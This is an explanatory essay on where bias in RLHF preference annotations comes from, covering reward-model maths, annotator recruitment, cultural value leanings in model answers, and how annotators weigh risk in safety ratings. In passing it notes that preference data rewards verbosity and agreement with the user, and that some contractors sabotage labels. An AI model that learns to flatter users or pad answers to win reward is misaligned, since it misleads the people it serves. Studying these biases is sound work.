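# Bias in Human Preference Annotations: Where It Comes From, Why It Cannot Be Fully Removed, and How to Make It Explicit

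## How human judgments become a training signal, and what counts as bias

Preference annotation means comparing or rating an AI model's answers so that its developer can train the model towards the answers people judge better. The people who do this are annotators, though companies also call them raters, labelers or reviewers. A language model starts out as a program that continues text, and annotators' choices do much to turn it into an assistant with a recognisable manner. These choices influence when it helps or refuses, how long its answers are, and how warm they sound.

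Developers rely on human judgments because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert adds in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. An early commercial case was InstructGPT, a family of models trained with humans in the loop. OpenAI had made these models the default on its API by January 2022, according to its *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 95 papers in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* and found it unclear how to collect human feedback without bias, especially when preferences and values are highly subjective.

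### From a comparison to a score

For example, a user writes that a colleague keeps claiming credit for her work and asks what to do. The developer has a model write two answers, called candidate responses. Answer A tells her to confront the colleague and copy in their manager. Answer B suggests a private conversation, so that the colleague can put things right without being embarrassed. An annotator reads both and picks one. The candidates normally come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models have different writing habits and judgments about one model's habits transfer imperfectly to another's.

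Many annotation forms use a scale instead of a simple choice between two responses, for instance five points from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used eight points, which leaves no midpoint for a tie. Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the scale to a win or loss before training, which discards most of this detail. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a public dataset from Nvidia, keeps the strength of each preference and the annotator's written reason for it. Few other developers publish anything comparable. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

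A win means only that the annotator chose one answer over the alternative shown. Both answers may be wrong, or both may be fine, and the annotator still has to choose.

From thousands of such choices the developer fits a reward model, usually a language model altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

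P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. For this difference of 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73.

To fit the reward model, the developer works backward from choices to scores, adjusting the model until the formula gives the highest possible probability to the choices annotators made. If 73 of 100 annotators chose A, the best-fitting gap in scores is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. This gap depends only on the share of votes, not on who cast them or why.

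The formula also assumes that r is the same for everybody. Perhaps each of the hundred annotators wavered and had a 73 percent chance of choosing A. Or perhaps 73 of them firmly believe in confronting people and 27 firmly believe in sparing them embarrassment. The votes and the fitted score are the same in both cases, but in the second case the score represents a compromise that nobody holds.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the scores are reliable only for text that resembles what annotators saw. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It passes on any lean in the annotators' choices and, under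 some conditions, amplifies it.

Two common variants of this process still depend on human judgment. Direct preference optimization drops the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly, making chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced, a language model compares answers using a list of principles that people wrote. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026) counts constitutional AI among the settings that treat human judgments as ground truth, and argues that what annotation data contains matters as much as how algorithms use it.

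### The people who rate ChatGPT

Companies say little about how they collect these judgments, so much of the recent public detail comes from leaks. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the news site 404 Media, used instruction guides, Slack channels and the rating system itself to describe how hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. The contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to be asking for, then rates and critiques a set of answers that ChatGPT generated.

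In the middle stage, the user who wrote the prompt takes no part in the rating, so the contractor judges the answers by guessing what she wanted. Sometimes the contractor has a summary of what the user has asked before and roughly where in the world she may live.

Under one guide, contractors are to reward answers that grasp the user's intent and give helpful, accurate assistance in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". They also steer ChatGPT away from flattery and from presenting itself as human. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), a summary of the same reporting, adds that the project does not grade accuracy beyond obvious mistakes. Contractors therefore mostly judge tone, tact, and whether the answer fits the request. One contractor reported earning more than $50 an hour and receiving instructions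 that keep changing and often contradict each other.

In a second article, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) gives a higher figure. OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document. Several were fired for using AI to do their work, which the rules prohibit. Contractors who check others' work may not even use Grammarly. When AI use goes undetected, the dataset records a model's judgment as a person's.

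Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it, like OpenAI, uses human review to improve its models. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic does this for users who switch the setting on, and that the company says it removes account identifiers first. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, so it is hard to say how much human ratings influence a finished model.

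### Noise and systematic bias

Another contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes pick answers at random without paying attention, and at other times deliberately pick the worst answer to sabotage the training. Both habits spoil the data, but adding annotators helps only with the random answers.

Suppose a user asks in which year two countries signed a treaty. Answer A is short and right, answer B is long and wrong, and annotators are instructed to choose the accurate one. The annotators are honest but careless: each picks A 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. A single annotator's choice is therefore right 70 percent of the time, while a majority vote of eleven is right about 92 percent of the time. These errors are noise, which is random error that averages out as judgments accumulate.

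Suppose annotators mistake length for thoroughness, so that each picks the short, correct answer only 30 percent of the time. A majority vote of eleven such annotators picks it only about 8 percent of the time. The ten extra annotators make the labels less accurate but also make them look more reliable. This is systematic bias, a lean in one direction, relative to a stated standard, that more judgments of the same kind do not average out.

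Lambert lists verbosity, a preference for longer answers, among the known biases of preference data, along with formatting habits, a tendency to agree with the user, and the outsized influence of an answer's opening words.

The contractor's two habits affect the score gap differently. If 80 of 100 attentive annotators would choose A, the gap is 1.39. If a fifth of the 100 flip coins instead, the expected vote for A falls to 74 and the gap to 1.05. The reward model then learns too weak a preference however many votes are collected, but A still wins, and more votes make that clearer. If the same fifth always choose B, the expected vote for A falls to 64 and the gap to 0.58. If enough annotators did this, B would win, and collecting more votes from the same mixture would confirm the wrong result.

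One saboteur among hundreds of annotators probably changes little, as this contractor suspected. A bias that nearly all annotators share is more worrying, partly because the usual check doesn't detect it. Developers often measure how often annotators agree and treat high agreement as a sign of good data. But if 19 in 20 annotators mistakenly prefer the long wrong answer, two annotators picked at random will agree about 90 percent of the time.

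### Biased by what standard

Anyone can check annotators' judgments about the date of a treaty by looking it up, but there is no such reference for advice about a colleague who takes credit for someone else's work. If 73 out of 100 people prefer the answer that recommends confrontation, it is unclear what it would mean to call that result biased.

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" in an older, neutral sense to mean deviation from a standard. An estimate is statistically biased when it deviates from a true value, such as the actual figure for a population, and a judgment is morally biased when it deviates from a moral norm. Legal and social norms define further kinds of bias. The same thing can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Their example is a self-driving car that learns only from Pittsburgh traffic. It may show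 no bias relative to Pittsburgh but be badly skewed relative to the whole United States, where its makers mean to sell it.

They also show that the standards can conflict. Suppose a developer trains a system to allocate healthcare, and existing allocation is unjust. Data that accurately reflects current practice is statistically unbiased, but a system trained on it learns the injustice. The developer might then deliberately train on data that reflects the desired allocation, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. An instruction to "remove the bias" therefore needs to specify which bias.

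For value judgments, bias means deviation from a chosen norm. No instrument measures whether an answer to the aggrieved employee is "appropriately warm", or whether she ought to protect her colleague's dignity. Another hundred annotators, raised with different manners, might favour the private word by the same margin of 73 to 27, and neither group would have misread anything.

A developer can define the true value as the share of all ChatGPT users who would prefer answer A, and estimate it from a proper sample. This makes the problem statistical again and is often sensible, but someone must first decide whose preferences count and how much weight each person gets. Here, users count equally, but the developer could instead have chosen the residents of one country, everyone the advice affects (including the colleague), or employment lawyers, and could have weighted their votes differently.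 These decisions set the norm before any sampling begins. Even if moral questions have true answers regardless of what anyone thinks, a developer can learn them only through somebody's judgment, and must still say whose.

Once a norm is written down, whether annotators depart from it is a matter of fact, not taste. If the guide says that warmth suits replies to messages about a bereavement, and annotators mark down every warm reply, their error is systematic, and adding annotators with the same habit will not correct it. The statistical and moral senses of bias also overlap in practice. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025) argues that statistical bias can produce morally significant bias. In a well-known case from the labelling of abusive language, annotators unfamiliar with African-American Vernacular English often label friendly phrases in it as hateful. This is a factual error about meaning,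 but a filter trained on their labels then unjustly flags harmless posts by Black speakers more often than harmless posts by other people.

This account of the case comes from *Bias in, Bias out* (Cui, Huang and Adel, 2025), which defines annotation bias as systematic distortion introduced during labelling. The definition works well when everyone can agree on what the undistorted label would be, but otherwise calling a label distorted assumes a standard they have not agreed on. The paper also warns that when developers treat disagreement between annotators as noise, majority voting can suppress a minority's view and introduce a systematic bias of its own. The 27 people who preferred the private word may have made no mistake, in which case a larger sample would have no error to correct.

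Danks and London conclude that any claim of bias has to specify the standard it relies on. Preference data seldom comes with a stated standard. The choice of standard depends on the role annotators' judgments are supposed to play, and Coyne (2026) observes that even this role is rarely explicit. A developer who corrects a dataset without naming the standard replaces one unstated leaning with another, and outsiders have no way to object to either. The aim examined here is therefore for developers to make bias explicit as well as try to remove it. This means stating and recording whose judgment shaped the data, on which question and by which standard, so that others can examine the choice and change it.

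Three sources of bias need such a record: the cultural norms annotators bring with them, how much risk they accept before preferring a more cautious answer, and how the task presents the question. Cui and colleagues instead divide bias into what comes from instructions, from annotators, and from cultural context, and they stress that these kinds compound. If a homogeneous group follows narrow guidelines to label a dialect that none of them speaks, all three kinds bias the labels. Their scheme has no separate category for risk tolerance, although an annotator who fears harm and one who fears unhelpfulness can read the same guideline and choose opposite answers.

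## Cultural norms: who annotates and which answers they are offered

Culture affects preference data in three ways: developers recruit some people and not others, annotators bring their own understanding of words such as "helpful", and they can choose only among answers a model has written. Most criticism of preference data concerns recruitment, but recent experiments suggest that a narrow choice of answers can hide annotators' values even when recruitment is good.

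### Who the annotators are

Early preference datasets relied on very few people. The 2022 dataset Anthropic HH contains 169,352 comparisons, all in English. They came from 115 annotators, 28 of whom made most of the choices, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026). The dataset doesn't link choices to individual annotators, so nobody can check whether people of different backgrounds chose differently.

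In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to supply the missing information. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the crowdworking site Prolific. Each participant filled in a survey about their background, values and views on how an AI should behave. Most then held six conversations with language models: two on anything they liked, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset links each rating to a pseudonymous profile of the participant who gave it.

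The ratings show that the choice of annotators affects which model wins. Google's palm-2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, llama-7b ranked seven places lower in Asia, and mistral-7b ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences may be noise, since the choice of best model among the top ten also varied between random samples of 100 participants.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated a developer letting a sample of 100 people pick one model for everybody, then measured how much the wider population liked it. In the US data, all-male samples tended to pick models that the population liked less than those picked by representative samples. All-white samples did slightly better than representative ones on the population's average rating. But their picks left non-white participants worse off, which a developer looking only at the average would miss.

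PRISM's participants are far from representative of the world's population. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) points out that more than 65 percent are white and more than 40 percent come from the US or UK. This is partly because Prolific could supply census-matched samples only in those two countries, and each sample needed at least 300 people. All participants also had to work in English, and a crowdworker in Japan who completes a 70-minute task in English is probably not a typical resident.

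Recruitment matters within one country too. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), pools of African American and LGBTQ annotators in the US rated some online comments differently from control pools. Models trained on labels from the African American and LGBTQ pools could outperform models trained on larger datasets labelled by randomly assigned annotators.

### Which answers annotators can choose from

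Some users who write "I'm struggling with a loss" would like an answer that affirms their faith, while others would like a secular one, such as a reminder that healing takes time. Zhang and colleagues use this example to show how a dataset can omit a preference. If the model writes only secular answers, religious annotators still have to pick one of them. They might pick the shortest, or the one that suggests calling a friend. The dataset then records their preference for a short answer or for that suggestion, but not their preference for an answer that affirms their faith. Recruiting more religious annotators doesn't help, because they see the same answers.

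To find out how often this happens, the researchers needed a way to describe the values in an answer. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey:

- **Traditional versus secular-rational values.** Traditional values emphasise religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority, and national pride. Secular-rational values put less weight on these and more on reason and individual autonomy.
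- **Survival versus self-expression values.** Survival values emphasise economic and physical security, and go with low trust and tolerance. Self-expression values emphasise environmental protection, acceptance of foreigners, equality for women and LGBTQ people, and a say in political and economic decisions.

The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India). The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" or a request for a wedding toast. For each prompt, Meta's model Llama-3.3-70B generated answers reflecting different values. The researchers picked three by hand, one for each end of a value dimension and a balanced one, and added the model's default answer as a fourth option. About 70 percent of the prompts tested the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, and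 the rest tested individualism or gender roles. Each participant saw 20 prompts, translated where necessary, and chose a favourite answer to each.

A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Someone who made four traditional, four balanced and two secular-rational choices would score 0.4 on the first dimension. In all five countries, scores centred on the balanced middle but spread widely, with a substantial share of people in each of the four corners.

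The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely, and used GPT-4o to judge which way each answer leaned compared with the balanced one. In English, nearly every model leaned towards both secular-rational and self-expression values. To compare models with people, the researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. Only 41 percent did, while the other 59 percent were more traditional than every model, more survival-oriented than every model, or both. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some shifted towards traditional and survival values.

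The human scores leave out every occasion on which a participant chose the default answer, so the 59 percent figure does not mean that 59 percent of people dislike what models write. Participants chose the default 61 percent of the time in the US and 35 percent of the time in India. The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave that side two of the four options. When they put the choices back, people's scores moved towards self-expression, but many people in every country stayed on the survival side, and scores on the traditional dimension stayed balanced. Many people in all five countries therefore sometimes wanted an answer that models seldom write.

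The 21 models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the lean has persisted. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) put survey questions to 12 models and again found them clustered at Western, self-expressive positions. However, measurement noise exceeded the differences between models in 42 percent of valid model-question pairs, so the direction of the lean is much better established than any one model's position.

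### Making the candidates differ

Developers usually get candidate responses by running a model several times with some randomness in its choice of words. The randomness changes the wording much more than the values. On average across the models Zhang and colleagues tested, 15 percent of four-answer sets contained at least one traditional answer, and 30 percent contained at least one survival answer.

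Traditional answers must be rare. If each answer independently has the same chance p of being traditional, a set of four contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^4. Setting this equal to 0.15 gives a p of about 0.04. At that rate, an annotator would have to read 23 answers to have a 60 percent chance of seeing a traditional one. The rate surely varies between prompts, so the annotator would have to read even more.

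The proposed remedy is negatively-correlated sampling, which means generating the candidates so that including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The researchers did this with one instruction, asking a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single output, so that it produced each response with the earlier ones in its context. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15 to 60 percent, and coverage of survival values from 30 to 53 percent, although the instruction mentioned neither.

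They then tested whether the change affects what a model can learn. They paired PRISM prompts with three sets of candidate responses: independent samples from one model, the original PRISM answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from one model. GPT-4o acted as the annotator for all three sets, always choosing the answer closest to a given value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on either independently sampled set expressed the chosen value little more often than before, while those fine-tuned on the negatively correlated set beat their original versions at expressing it about 70 to 90 percent of the time.

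So even an annotator who cared only about tradition could not have taught a model to value it by choosing among PRISM's answers. PRISM recruited widely and invited people to talk about religion and politics, but the answers from its 21 models were too similar to give them much choice. The experiment's one weakness is that GPT-4o both labelled the data and scored the results. This allows a fair comparison between the three sets, but doesn't show how people would rate the trained models.

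Zhang and colleagues used the new method to build a public dataset called Community Alignment, with annotators from the same five countries:

| | Anthropic HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Choices linked to annotators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

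The last row matters for any claim about culture. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so participants from two countries may rate a model differently because they asked it different things. Different prompts can't explain disagreement among ten people who judge the same answers to the same prompt.

Negatively correlated sampling solves only part of the problem. Two in five sets still contained no traditional answer, and a language model still writes the candidates, so religious annotators are choosing among a model's predictions of what religious people want to hear.

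### Testing reward models for cultural awareness

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is one of several tests of whether reward models can recognise answers that suit different cultures. It gave six models, four of them general language models acting as judges, pairs of answers that expressed different values. With no information about the user, all six favoured secular answers, such as ones that gave God little importance, and leaned moderately towards self-expression. The paper classifies 29 percent of about 94,000 World Values Survey respondents as holding that combination of values, and 41 percent as holding the opposite one.

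Describing the user helped only partly. The best models chose the right answer less than 75 percent of the time when given a full profile, with about 200 statements of the user's values and four of their preferred style. They were right more than 99 percent of the time when given only the relevant statements, partly because the researchers had kept only pairs that a strong model judged correctly with that help. Still, the gap suggests that reward models can apply a stated value but have trouble finding the relevant one. When a user's values and preferred style pointed to different answers, all six models tended to follow the style.

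*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on CARB, a benchmark covering ten cultures in which a model must pick the one culturally appropriate answer out of four. The best model averaged 76.5 percent, and values were the hardest of the four domains. Weaker models were more sensitive to surface features than to content. Deleting a cultural label or switching an answer's language changed their scores more than changing the answer's cultural fact did.

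*CRISP* (2026) describes two small reward models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, trained on preferences about cultural norms. They picked better answers to culturally specific questions than much larger general-purpose reward models did, so model size is probably not the main obstacle to judging such answers well.

None of these tests shows how much of the lean comes from annotators, because a reward model starts as a language model already trained on a great deal of Western text. CARB also treats one answer per culture as correct. That is reasonable for the meaning of an idiom but less so for values, because people in the same country often disagree about them.

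### What annotators think the question asks

Two annotators can hold the same values and still disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third something the user can act on. All three might agree that advising the aggrieved employee to have a private word is kinder and that advising her to confront her colleague is more direct, but still disagree about which advice is more helpful.

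In psychometrics, a question has measurement invariance when it measures the same thing in every group that answers it. If a question lacks this property, an average across groups mixes answers to what are effectively different questions.

People use the same words for different things. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines the instructions that PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote for an imaginary AI. Truthfulness was by far the most popular request, at 49 percent. Among the people who elaborated on it, some wanted cited sources or expert consensus, some wanted to hear all sides, and some wanted facts that other people find politically incorrect. The paper also cites the Global AI Dialogues, in which people in several countries agreed that AI in education should be accessible. Nigerian participants took this to be about the quality of the output,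 whereas Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalisation.

The researchers had the same problem when two people sorted the PRISM instructions into categories. The two agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and this seems to be partly because each had a stable but different idea of what belonged under "helpful".

Checking annotators for consistency doesn't reveal this. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give the same answers next month. A better tool is differential item functioning analysis, which looks for questions that work differently in different groups even after allowing for how generous each person is. In a simple version, annotators answer several yes-or-no questions about each response, and the analyst fits this formula to their answers:

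P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s + l − d)))

Here s is the quality of the response, l is the annotator's leniency, and d is how hard it is to get a "yes" to this question. Suppose two annotators from different groups judge the same response and are equally lenient on the other questions, so that s + l is 1 for both. If d is 0 for "Is this helpful?" in both groups, each will say yes 73 percent of the time. If the best-fitting d is 0 in the first group and 1 in the second, the second annotator will say yes only 50 percent of the time. General leniency can't explain the gap, because l is the same for both annotators.

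The analysis flags a question without showing what went wrong, so someone still has to ask annotators how they understood it. It also misses cases where one group reads every question more strictly, because the result looks like ordinary strictness.

Researchers have applied related methods to hate speech. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) describes a UC Berkeley corpus of about 50,000 comments. The corpus's creators used a model of this family to separate the severity of a comment from the difficulty of the question and the leniency of the annotator. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) used factor analysis to compare groups of annotators. It found that patterns of answers to hate-speech questions differed by age and personality, but it did not compare countries.

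Ordinary preference data rarely allows this check, because it requires several questions about the same quality and some information about each annotator. Yet the result would change what a developer should do. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that personalised answers may be appropriate when groups differ in their values, but that the developer should fix the question when groups read it differently.

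### What nationality says about one annotator

One objection to explaining annotators' choices by their culture is that people in the same country disagree a great deal. Inferring what an individual will do from their group's average is called the ecological fallacy.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much knowing an annotator's demographic group helps predict their labels. They trained a model to predict each annotator's labels, using 111,780 judgments by 5,002 annotators on whether online comments were toxic. Adding components for the annotator's gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve the predictions, and assigning annotators to groups at random worked about as well.

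This is good but limited evidence against treating people as representatives of a demographic group. The model had already learned from each annotator's own labels, about 22 per person in the full sample, so the experiment tested whether group membership adds anything to those labels. As the authors accept, group membership may still be informative to a developer who knows nothing else about a person. All the annotators lived in the US, so the study couldn't test nationality.

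The Community Alignment survey supports the objection. On its everyday prompts, Zhang, Milli and colleagues found large differences in values within each country but little difference between countries. Inglehart and Welzel built their dimensions from questions about God, abortion and national pride, and requests for travel tips may not bring out the same divisions. For everyday prompts, offering the existing annotators a wider choice of answers would probably achieve more than reweighting annotators by country. Country may matter more for other judgments, such as the safety ratings that US and Indian annotators gave in the DICES dataset.

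Agarwal and colleagues provide evidence on the other side. They took 500 respondents to the Integrated Values Survey, 100 from each of five countries, and trained a simple classifier to predict each respondent's country from all of their answers. The classifier was correct 89.4 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance.

Both findings can be true. Suppose people in two countries answer 40 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and on every question 60 percent say yes in the first country and 40 percent in the second. Knowing someone's country lets you predict any one of their answers with only 60 percent accuracy, but you can identify their country from all 40 answers about 90 percent of the time, because each answer adds a little evidence.

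A modest difference between groups can also decide what a reward model learns. If 60 percent of people in one country and 40 percent in another prefer answer A, a model trained only on annotators from the first country would tend to favor A, while one trained only on annotators from the second would tend to favor the alternative. This is a good reason to recruit annotators from many countries, even though nationality doesn't reliably predict what a particular user wants.

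Agarwal and colleagues partly avoid the problem by asking 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of values commonly held in their country, instead of which they personally preferred. This method can measure a norm without a representative sample, provided people know their own country well. But a model that does well on this test may still serve users badly when they disagree with most people in their country.

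## Risk tolerance: where annotators draw the line between help and harm

Annotators who share a culture and read the question the same way can still disagree about whether an answer is too risky to give. Suppose a user took a painkiller an hour ago, still has a headache, and asks whether she can take a second kind. One response gives her the usual dose of the second drug. The other declines and tells her to ask a pharmacist. The first answer is fine for most people, but a few have an ulcer or a kidney problem that makes the second drug dangerous. An annotator who thinks the first answer is too risky picks the refusal, and the dataset records the choice without the reason.

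### The risk threshold

Let p be the probability that the answer does harm. Call the good it does when it is safe b, and the damage it does when it is harmful L, both measured by how much the annotator cares about them. If a refusal is worth zero, the answer is worth (1 − p)b − pL on average. The annotator prefers the answer when this is above zero, which means when

p < b / (b + L)

The right-hand side is the annotator's risk threshold, the probability of harm above which they prefer a refusal or a more cautious answer. It depends only on the ratio of L to b.

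Suppose the medical evidence puts the chance of harm at 2 percent. One annotator thinks the harm would be 20 times as bad as the relief would be good, so they accept a chance of harm up to 1/21, or 4.8 percent, and prefer the answer. Another thinks the harm would be 100 times as bad, which lowers their threshold to 1/101, or about 1.0 percent, so they prefer the refusal. They agree on every fact, including how likely the harm is and what it would do to the user's body, so a pharmacologist could not show that either of them is mistaken.

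Often, though, annotators disagree about facts, and a judgment of "too risky" mixes these disagreements with differences in values. An annotator may think harm is more likely than others do, or may expect worse harm, such as internal bleeding instead of a stomach ache. They may also be what economists call risk-averse, preferring a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average result. Or they may care who gets hurt. A user who is asking for herself accepts the risk when she swallows the tablet, but if she is asking for her elderly father, he may not know about the risk.

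With invented numbers, each of these differences turns the same answer into a refusal:

| Annotator | Chance of harm | Damage relative to benefit | Threshold | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 2% | 20 | 4.8% | Answer |
| Thinks harm more likely | 6% | 20 | 4.8% | Refusal |
| Expects a worse injury | 2% | 100 | 1.0% | Refusal |
| Dislikes risk, so counts losses five times over | 2% | 20 × 5 | 1.0% | Refusal |
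| Counts harm to the father five times over | 2% | 20 × 5 | 1.0% | Refusal |

Better medical information might change the minds of the annotators who expect more frequent or worse harm, but it wouldn't change the mind of the annotator who dislikes risk or the one who worries about the father. Preference data contains only the last column, so a developer can't tell which annotators to inform.

To measure thresholds directly, a researcher would have to tell annotators the probability of harm and raise it, for example from 1 in 500 to 1 in 20, until each person switches to preferring the refusal. None of the annotation studies below did this. They show how much people's overall judgments of harm differ, but only sometimes why. Some of the variation is also inconsistency, since a person may rate the same item differently on another day.

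### How much annotators' traits explain

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, built a benchmark around borderline requests. They had a language model rewrite each of 5,692 seed requests at eleven levels of harm. In a series about firearms, the mildest version asks about the legal steps for buying a gun, a middle one asks how no-questions-asked private sales work, and the most harmful asks for a guide to smuggling. An algorithm then selected 150 prompts, 64 percent of them from the three middle levels.

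One hundred annotators in the US each rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100, imagining that an AI assistant gave a helpful and accurate response to each. A question about the weather in Seattle was set at 0, and a request for help with trafficking children at 100. Annotators placed everything else between these two examples according to their own values.

Annotators largely agreed about the extremes. A few obviously harmless prompts, added as a check, averaged 7, and a few obviously harmful ones averaged 92. Annotators disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range. One prompt that divided them was a question about which objects appear most often in self-harm cases in the academic literature.

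The researchers then tested what predicted the ratings. Features of the prompt, such as the kind of harm involved, explained 27 percent of the variance. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 percent, or 6.9 percent when the analysis also included combinations of traits. For instance, ratings differed more by politics among people with more experience of online toxicity.

Immediate dangers such as child harm, self-harm and crime raised ratings, while psychological and social harm were associated with lower ones. Annotators who had seen more toxicity online or used social media more often gave higher ratings. More educated, male and liberal annotators gave lower ones. The researchers measured moral values, empathy and familiarity with AI, but not willingness to take risks, so the annotators who gave higher ratings may have lower thresholds, or they may expect more harm.

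The 2.3 percent share is small partly because the prompts range from innocent to appalling, which leaves less of the total variance for differences between people to explain. Even a small share can decide borderline cases. If we combined the traits into one score that explained 2.3 percent of the variance, its correlation with the ratings would be the square root of 0.023, or about 0.15. People one standard deviation above average on this score would therefore rate prompts about 0.15 standard deviations higher.

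Suppose a prompt's average rating sits exactly on the line between answering and refusing, and ratings follow a bell curve. About 56 percent of people with high trait scores will put the prompt on the harmful side, compared with 44 percent of those equally far below average. If the score explains 6.9 percent of the variance, the split is 60 to 40. For a prompt two standard deviations above the line, the smaller effect produces almost no difference, with 98 percent of the high scorers and 97 percent of the low scorers putting it on the harmful side. A developer's choice between these two groups therefore barely changes the labels for clear cases but reverses the majority for borderline ones.

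Traits also miss much of what is stable about an individual. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts, it predicted that person's ratings of the other 50 with an average error of about 20 points, compared with about 25 points when it was given the whole group's average ratings instead. This fits the earlier finding on toxicity labels, where demographic groups added little to what a model had learned from each annotator's own choices.

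Some of that stable difference may only be a habit of using high or low numbers, which is hard to rule out. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, four annotators ranked categories of harm almost identically, but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. Each gave the highest ratings to harms close to their own disability, which suggests that their ratings depend partly on who would be hurt. When they had to label model responses as either harmful or safe, they disagreed on 27 percent of 525 cases. People who see the same dangers but draw the line in different places would be expected to disagree like this, though four annotators are too few to establish that this is the cause.

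### Safety ratings in the DICES dataset

Li and colleagues asked about users' requests, while an older dataset from Google covers a chatbot's replies. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) took conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and had an unusually large number of annotators judge the chatbot's last reply.

The dataset has two parts. In one, 173 annotators in the US and India rated 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. In the other, 123 annotators in the US, recruited to balance race and age, all rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers dropped 19 of these annotators for careless work, which left 104.

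For each of the 350 conversations, annotators answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A single "yes" from an annotator made their overall rating "unsafe". The rule itself is cautious. If an annotator had an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question, they would rate about 28 percent of safe conversations "unsafe".

Even so, the annotators were more lenient than Google's own safety experts. The experts called 30 percent of the conversations unsafe that the majority of annotators called safe, and the reverse happened in only 4 percent. Random error is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result. These experts write the guidelines for annotators, so they may have recognised dangers that others missed. They may also have had a lower threshold for calling a conversation unsafe. Either way, a developer who replaces experts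 with a crowd, or a crowd with experts, changes how readily conversations are labelled unsafe.

Several groups of researchers have reanalysed the data to see who disagrees with whom. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Seventy percent of the 23 Black annotators called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White annotators. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence in the US explains the difference.

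Across all the conversations, neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but combinations of the two did. South Asian women were less likely than White annotators to call a conversation safe, while East Asian women were less likely to call one unsafe.

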